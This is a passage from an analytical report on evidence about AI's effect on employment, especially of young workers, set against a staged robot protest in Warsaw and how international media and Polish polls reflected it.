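Alongside Kuliś's warning, Notes from Poland cited *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of recent research written by three economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Part of its evidence that AI had only a small overall effect on jobs in the United States was a comparison of five groups of workers, ranked by their occupations' exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were already destroying exposed jobs in large numbers, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed group.

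Surveys of employers gave similar results. In US Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the following two years, though this may be because growing firms are more likely to adopt it.

The unemployment comparison could miss graduates who have never had a job, who are among the people most likely to suffer, because statisticians normally assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. The economists looked at graduates separately. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and the economists thought AI might be partly responsible.

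*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined young workers in more detail. It used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Those firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. Their total employment grew by about 6% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and even employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%.

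Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

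Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused this. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and SIEPR cites two papers that date the fall in hiring to that period. The gap also shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown where they use it as an aid. Interest rates alone would not easily explain that pattern. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, likewise linked exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and inferred a slight effect on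 total unemployment.

### The Nordic registers

The most detailed European evidence comes from the Nordic countries, whose official registers cover nearly all workers. The registers are a better sample than ADP's clients, but researchers there disagree about young workers.

In Sweden, economists followed the entire workforce from 2019 to June 2025 and compared people working for the same employer. This helps rule out that workers exposed to AI were simply at struggling companies. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones, according to *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, a summary of the study on the research news service AlphaGalileo. The economists attributed a general fall in job adverts mainly to the weak economy. They concluded in ProMarket that generative AI was not reducing employment but was "changing who gets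 hired".

Finnish researchers repeated the American analysis with data on Finland's whole population and reached the opposite conclusion. In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026), they found no systematic displacement of young people and attributed the changes in employment to demographics.

Two Norwegian studies also found little evidence that AI had reduced employment. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) covered every private-sector job up to February 2026. It found that employment had grown by 0.1% since October 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono) used registers from 2015 to March 2025 and found no robust evidence that AI had displaced young workers. But Iacono said in AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* that it was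 "simply too early to tell", and that there were hints in the data of greater difficulty ahead for young applicants.

A large Danish study, which SIEPR also reviewed, found that AI had changed how workers spent their time but had not yet affected their employment, hours or pay. Pension Policy International's *AI and the US labour market* cites initial evidence that EU companies that adopted AI became more productive without replacing workers in the short term.

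The differences between countries may reflect how quickly firms adopted AI, how easily they can dismiss people, or when each study's data ended. These differences make it risky to apply the American 19% to Poland. No comparable Polish study has been found, so it is unknown whether young Poles in exposed jobs have fallen behind.

### How a small total can hide a large loss

The findings for the whole workforce and for young people are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Suppose that 200,000 Poles aged 22 to 25 would normally work in highly exposed occupations, an invented figure, and that employment fell 19% short of that. The 38,000 missing jobs would be a serious loss for the people concerned, but only about 0.2% of the 16.72 million jobs in the NASK study. Ordinary growth elsewhere could easily offset them.

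Unemployment figures might not show the loss either. A graduate who can't find work as an accountant may take a job in a shop, stay at university or move abroad, and none of these makes her unemployed in Poland. She may earn less for years, because people learn the skills for senior jobs in junior ones.

Employers may also be asking more of beginners. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), a study of job adverts in countries including Poland, found that junior roles with high AI exposure were seven times as likely as the least exposed junior roles to require traditionally senior skills such as leadership. A company could therefore keep advertising "junior" jobs that few beginners could get.

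### Why Polish unemployment rose

Registered unemployment in Poland was 5.9% in May 2026, up 0.8 percentage points in a year, according to *Rynek pracy, edukacja, kompetencje* (2026), a labour market review by the Polish Agency for Enterprise Development (PARP). It was 6.0% in January, up 0.3 points in a month, according to PARP's *Rynek pracy* (2026). Some of the January increase was probably seasonal, since building sites and farms need fewer people in winter, but seasonal changes don't explain the increase over the year to May.

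A change in the law probably accounts for part of the 0.8-point rise since May 2025. New rules on employment services took effect on 1 June 2025. They made it easier to register as unemployed and harder to lose that status, so the register could grow without anyone losing a job. Comparisons that begin after the change should be more informative, although its effects may have taken months to build up.

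The labour force survey counts people who say they are out of work and looking for it, whether or not they have registered. Its unemployment rate is usually well below the registered one. In their 2024 report, Gmyrek and colleagues put it at 3.1% for people of working age. Notes from Poland reported in June 2026 that experts considered the labour market to be in good shape despite the rise in unemployment. The current rate is low compared with about 20% when Poland joined the EU in 2004 and more than 10% in the early 2010s.

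Nobody appears to have shown that AI contributed to the recent rise in unemployment. It may have done so slightly, for instance by making some companies slower to hire office staff, but this can't be seen in the headline rate, which combines all occupations. AI adoption was also low at the end of 2024. In a NASK survey that December, 9.4% of workers said their workplace had introduced generative AI, and 44.5% said it had no plans to.

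### Fewer young workers

Poland's ageing population makes the effects of AI easier to absorb but also harder to measure. The largest age groups in the potential workforce are between 30 and 49, and the smallest are between 15 and 24. As older employees retire, fewer young people are available to replace them, so AI may fill some of the vacancies without displacing anyone.

But the jobs people retire from are often ones that generative AI can't do. In the NASK study, 26.1% of working women and 15.6% of working men aged 55 to 64 had exposed jobs, compared with 47.8% and 22.7% of those aged 15 to 24. A 23-year-old who trained as a bookkeeper could fill a vacancy for a roofer only if she were willing and able to retrain.

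A shrinking population of young people can also be mistaken for an effect of AI. If there are 5% fewer Poles aged 22 to 25 than a few years ago, the number of young clerks may fall by 5% even if AI has no effect. Researchers therefore have to compare young clerks with young people in work less exposed to AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, or use the share of each age group that has a job.

### Past data and coming years

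The evidence contradicts the claim that AI is already causing mass unemployment, in Poland or elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about the coming years, which were Kuliś's main concern.

During 2026, AI agents became much better at carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and few of the studies cover more than the beginning of that period. The Swedish data end in June 2025 and Facius and Iacono's in March 2025. The ILO's scores describe what generative AI could do at the start of 2025.

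Gmyrek and colleagues argued in 2025 that the variety of tasks in most jobs protected workers from full automation. A program that could only read an invoice still needed a clerk to enter it, query a wrong amount and file the result. An agent that does all of this in sequence leaves the clerk much less to do, even if no single task score has changed. The ILO described its estimates as an upper limit on the jobs that AI could affect, but that limit applied to the technology of early 2025 and may now be too low.

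Companies take time to adopt a technology, even after it works. American firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the large economic gains came only in the late 1990s, after they had retrained staff and reorganised their work. The SIEPR review put the share of American firms using AI at about 20% on the most conservative measure. A Polish company that wants an agent to handle its invoices has to connect it to the accounting system, check its mistakes and decide who is responsible if it pays the wrong supplier. AI may spread faster than computers did, since it runs on machines that companies already own, but even if its abilities jump suddenly, employment will not fall as quickly.

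Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could push unemployment to 20%. Poland would reach that rate only if losses spread far beyond the most exposed jobs. If half of the 817,500 most exposed jobs disappeared and none of the workers found other work, unemployment would rise by a little over two percentage points. That would be a serious recession for office workers, but Poland's labour market was far worse in 2004. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because no existing study supports a forecast of how many of those jobs will disappear.

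### What would show displacement beginning

The registered unemployment rate would probably be one of the last figures to show the effect of AI. A better early sign would be hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed occupations, compared with less exposed ones. If both fell, a weak economy would be the more likely cause, but if only hiring into exposed occupations fell, and kept falling for a year or more, AI would become a credible explanation.

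Other countries already publish similar figures. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a monthly dashboard of American employment by age and exposure, and Hernæs and Kostøl run one for Norway. Poland could probably build its own. Since May 2021, employers have had to give an occupation code when they register a worker with ZUS, the social insurance institution. These codes use the classification that NASK scored, so officials could match new hires to exposure levels without a new survey.

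A fall in hiring would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Stronger evidence would come from comparing companies that adopted AI with similar companies that did not, as long as the adopters had not already been shrinking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the losses in work where people use AI to replace tasks, and the same pattern in Poland would be hard to explain by interest rates or a shortage of young people.

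If displacement then spread beyond beginners, dismissals of experienced clerks and bookkeepers would rise faster than those in other occupations, and people who lost their jobs would take longer to find new ones. Pay in exposed occupations might also start to lag. In the American payroll records up to June 2026, experienced workers had not fallen behind, and firms were adjusting hiring rather than base pay.

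## Whether the coverage started a debate

Democratism wrote on Facebook that the robots had come "to start a public debate about AI, automation and the future of work", IntelliNews reported. In its follow-up post, it claimed only that they had put the issue in front of the public. That is much easier to achieve, because an event can reach millions of readers without anyone replying to it. A debate would need responses from others, such as a trade union saying which protections it wants, an employers' association objecting to the cost, or a member of parliament putting a question to the minister.

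### How the story spread

Super Express covered the protest that afternoon, and AFP's dispatch had spread the story abroad by the evening. In Greece, HuffPost published Κολυβά (2026), *Πρωτοφανής διαδήλωση στη Πολωνία*, at 19:38 Warsaw time. The Straits Times followed at 21:49, and The Sun, a Nigerian newspaper, published its version, Agbo (2026), *30 robots protest over AI threats to job in Poland*, about an hour later. Al Jazeera English also posted about the protest on X that day, calling the organisers "campaigners".

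Euronews, IntelliNews and Notes from Poland published fuller accounts on 8 September. After that, mainly technology and gaming sites covered the story. TechSpot published *In a bizarre twist, robots protest in Poland* around 10 September. One Hungarian site ran the story on 12 September and another about two days later. The last of these seems to have been the final news report, about a week after the protest. The American articles about a "manufactured" panic then brought the protest up again.

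News outlets in Singapore, Nigeria and Ukraine carried AFP's quotations from the A3, Kuliś and the minister. The Ukrainian version, 24 Канал's *Роботів у Польщі вивели на протест проти штучного інтелекту*, credited the story to Tech Xplore, a technology news site. Most of the many people who read about the protest therefore read roughly the same few hundred words.

### What the short versions left out

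Six of the reports compare as follows. "Commercial interest" here means that the reader learns the protest might benefit the company behind it.

| Report | Language | Who acts in the headline | Names Delta Robots | Gives its commercial interest | Mentions the July law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times (AFP) | English | Robots | Only in a photo caption | No | Yes |
| Agbo | English | Robots | No | No | Yes |
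| 24 Канал | Ukrainian | Robots | No | No | Yes |
| IntelliNews | English | Robots | No | No | Yes |
| Hajdari | English | A Polish company | Yes | Hints at it | Yes |
| Notes from Poland | English | Robots, with "protest" in quotation marks | Yes | Yes | As a bill still in parliament |

Readers of the short versions mostly missed the company's role. Kuliś's own firm had launched the campaign and supplied the robots. AFP gave a clue by listing his jobs at a robotics company and an employment agency, but a reader in Lagos could easily have concluded that a worried insider had joined a civic campaign.

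The law got better coverage because AFP mentioned it and the reprints kept the mention. But it appeared in the last two paragraphs, so readers who stopped halfway might have thought Poland had no AI legislation. Notes from Poland reported the most about Delta Robots but was the only one of the six to describe the law as unfinished.

Journalists introduced some mistakes as they rewrote the story. On 11 September the Turkish site Haberler reported in *Polonya’da robotlar Dijital İşler Bakanlığı önünde protesto düzenledi* (2026) that the robots were protesting against the government's failure to regulate AI. Kuliś had actually complained that the government was doing too little, and the president had signed the AI systems act in July.

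24 Канал and Agbo both made the story more dramatic. 24 Канал wrote that the technology threatened to take work from millions of people, a number that AFP had not used. It also said Kuliś predicted catastrophic consequences if regulation came late, whereas he had told AFP, "we may soon have a problem". Agbo attributed to him the idea that the robots could "operate independently in public". Kuliś had said that they could move around freely, which was already more than the evidence supports.

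Unusually, Euronews made a company the subject of its headline, and it did so in four languages, but the verbs varied. In German, Euronews' *Roboteraufstand?* (2026) used *inszeniert*, which hints at theatre because it is a word for staging a play. The Polish edition, Euronews' *Bunt robotów?* (2026), used the neutral *organizuje* ("organises"). In the French headline, Euronews' *Révolte des robots ?* (2026), the company itself demonstrates.

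Other editors used the robots for a joke and then corrected the impression. The headline of one of the two Hungarian reports, PCWPlus.hu's *Robotok tüntettek Lengyelországban, hogy ne vegyék el az emberek munkáját*, describes robots demonstrating, but the line underneath explains that the machines have not become conscious "yet" and that their owners were demonstrating. The other, PCGURU's *Emberek helyett ROBOTOK tüntettek Varsóban az AI szigorúbb szabályozásáért*, noted that the A3 had answered questions on the organisers' behalf, which AFP did not state outright.

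The joke probably convinced very few people that the robots had organised themselves. It did more harm by drawing attention away from employment. The Polish site Instalki.pl filed Malinowski's article under entertainment. At the end of the AFP story, The Straits Times linked to two articles, one about Chinese humanoids for combat and one about AI as an "existential" risk, but to none about jobs.

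### Who replied

Gawkowski replied on the spot, and the six reports record no other response from anyone in power. Four of them quote a robot, but none quotes a trade union, an employers' association, an opposition politician or a worker whose job might be at risk.

All six appeared by the day after the protest, so unions had little time to prepare statements. Unions, employers or members of parliament may have responded later or in other outlets. The civil society groups that questioned the AI regulator's future chair that month had no known connection with the protest.

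The clearest measure of support is the number of signatures on Democratism's website. Notes from Poland counted 61 on 8 September. No later count has been found, nor has any further event or publication by Democratism between mid-September and early December. The group may have kept posting to its own followers without attracting coverage, but a campaign that was growing into the international movement Kuliś hoped for would probably have attracted some.

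Sixty-one is a very small number for a story reported around the world. In Poland, citizens need 100,000 signatures to submit a bill to the Sejm. An ordinary petition to a public authority needs only one, and the authority normally has to deal with it within three months. Even with the support it had, Democratism could therefore have obliged the labour ministry to consider a specific proposal, such as severance pay for agency workers.

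However, the 61 signatures were counted only a day after the protest, and the coverage did little to attract more. AFP mentioned Democratism's website but did not tell readers that they could sign anything there. Of the six reports, only the one in Notes from Poland did, and it was in English. The low count may therefore be due as much to few people knowing about the website as to few agreeing with it.

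### An experiment with petitions

People who worry about AI may still not act on that worry. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political messages about AI and automation make such people more likely to act. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

The researchers first asked what people knew and expected. They then divided respondents at random into four groups. One group read nothing further, and each of the others read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician:

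- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, and promised to do both.

Respondents had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. At the end of the survey, a link took people to the petition they had chosen, where they could sign it.

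In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points and cut willingness to sign by 3.5. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points and willingness to sign by 3.

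The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is a little too broad because it fits the optimistic and balanced messages but not the pessimistic one.

Democratism's website and Facebook posts were close to the balanced statement, since the movement accepted that some people would gain and insisted that it was not against technology. Kuliś was closer to the pessimistic statement when he called the effects on the labour market "spectacularly dangerous". In the experiment, the share of people willing to sign fell from 45% to 41.5% with the balanced statement, a drop of about 8%. If the same happened in Warsaw, Democratism might have had 66 signatures instead of 61 without the balanced tone.

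The gap between intending to sign and signing is much more relevant. Across all the groups, about 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. At that rate, 61 signatures would take roughly 2,000 people, even if someone asked each of them directly and gave them a link. Very few of AFP's readers reached a link to the petition.

Battiston and colleagues also added about 30 fake signatures to each petition before they started, so that people would not worry about being identifiable. They cite earlier research showing that the number of existing signatures affects how well a petition does. Visitors who saw only a few dozen signatures on Democratism's appeal may have been less inclined to add their own.

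The experiment is only a rough guide to a staged protest. It did not include Poland, and it took place almost two years earlier, when AI could do much less. Its respondents read a politician's argument carefully because they had to pass a test on it, whereas most people who saw the robots probably glanced at a picture or a headline. A protest can also have effects that a survey can't reproduce, such as getting a minister to come out or giving people something to talk about.

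When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer had any effect on their policy preferences. This result probably also applies to the Warsaw protest. If the effect of a carefully read argument fades that quickly, a single afternoon of robots waving flags is unlikely to have changed many minds for long, especially without a second event.

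### What Poles already thought

The number of signatures was low even though many Poles were concerned about AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja budzi strach nad Wisłą. Polacy obawiają się nie tylko zwolnień* (2026) gave the Polish results of a survey about AI by the American Pew Research Center, which covered more than 42,000 adults in 37 countries. In Poland, 59% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with a median of 46% across all the countries. Only 2% expected more jobs, 25% expected no change and 14% did not know. The share expecting losses was higher than in Germany (51%) and Italy (55%), but much lower than in the United States (71%) and South Korea (76%).

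Concern was also rising quickly in Poland, where the share of people mainly concerned about AI in daily life went from 37% to 45% in a year. Only Sweden had a larger increase. The rise was greatest among Poles aged 18 to 34, from 24% to 37%. The newspaper linked the fear of job losses to Poland's role as a European centre for outsourced office and IT services, and called that fear a rational calculation of risk. The link is plausible because those services are the kind of knowledge work AI software can do, but the survey figures alone cannot establish the cause.

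Pew did the interviews behind these results in the first half of 2026, according to PCh24.pl's *Polska w czołówce „globalnego lęku” przed AI?* (2026), though *Rzeczpospolita* published them on 23 September, two weeks after the protest. Most Poles therefore already expected job losses before Democratism became public. This partly undermines Kuliś's complaint that Poles were ignoring the issue, since they were worried even if they seldom argued about it. It also counts against the view that a campaign like his created the worry.

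Support for regulation predated the protest. In a telephone survey of 1,427 people by University of Warsaw researchers in April 2023, 40% thought the state needed to regulate and supervise AI, while 20% thought it unnecessary.

Attitudes to robots themselves are milder. The day before the protest, Rzeczpospolita's *Blisko 80 proc. Polaków akceptuje roboty w sklepach. Zaskakujące wyniki badania* (2026) reported that 79.6% of participants in a Polish study would accept robots doing at least some tasks in shops. They were most comfortable with simple tasks, such as giving prices or filling shelves. Arkadiusz Cybulski, a co-author of the study, put this down largely to curiosity about new machines, especially humanoids. Curiosity would help Delta Robots draw attention to its robots, but would not necessarily make people think about the workers robots replace.

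Two polls published in October had mixed results. In *Czy Polacy obawiają się sztucznej inteligencji?*, Cygan (2026) reported that six in ten Poles considered AI a threat to humanity. Rzeczpospolita's *Młodzi Polacy boją się sztucznej inteligencji, starsi widzą więcej plusów* (2026) reported that 36% saw more positive than negative effects from AI, while 31% saw more negative ones. Someone can hold both views, for example by finding AI useful at work but fearing what it may become.

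The October article also described young people as the most afraid. In Pew's survey, people under 35 were still less concerned than the population as a whole, 37% compared with 45%. Young people's worries may have continued to grow over the summer, or the two polls may have measured different things.

By the start of October, some of the Polish discussion had become more specific than Democratism's demands. Spider's Web's *Polacy chcą nowego podatku. Tak, dobrze czytasz* (2026) reported that Poles feared AI and robots enough to accept a new tax, provided they did not have to pay it themselves. A tax, which Democratism had not proposed, gives people definite questions to argue about, such as who should pay it and who should decide how to spend the money.

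Poles were already discussing AI and work before the protest, for example in Haszczyński's column on AI and migration, so the later articles are not evidence that the robots started the debate. No pollster appears to have asked Poles the same question shortly before and after 7 September. Pew repeats some of its questions every year, but its next results will reflect a whole year of AI news, of which the protest was a very small part.
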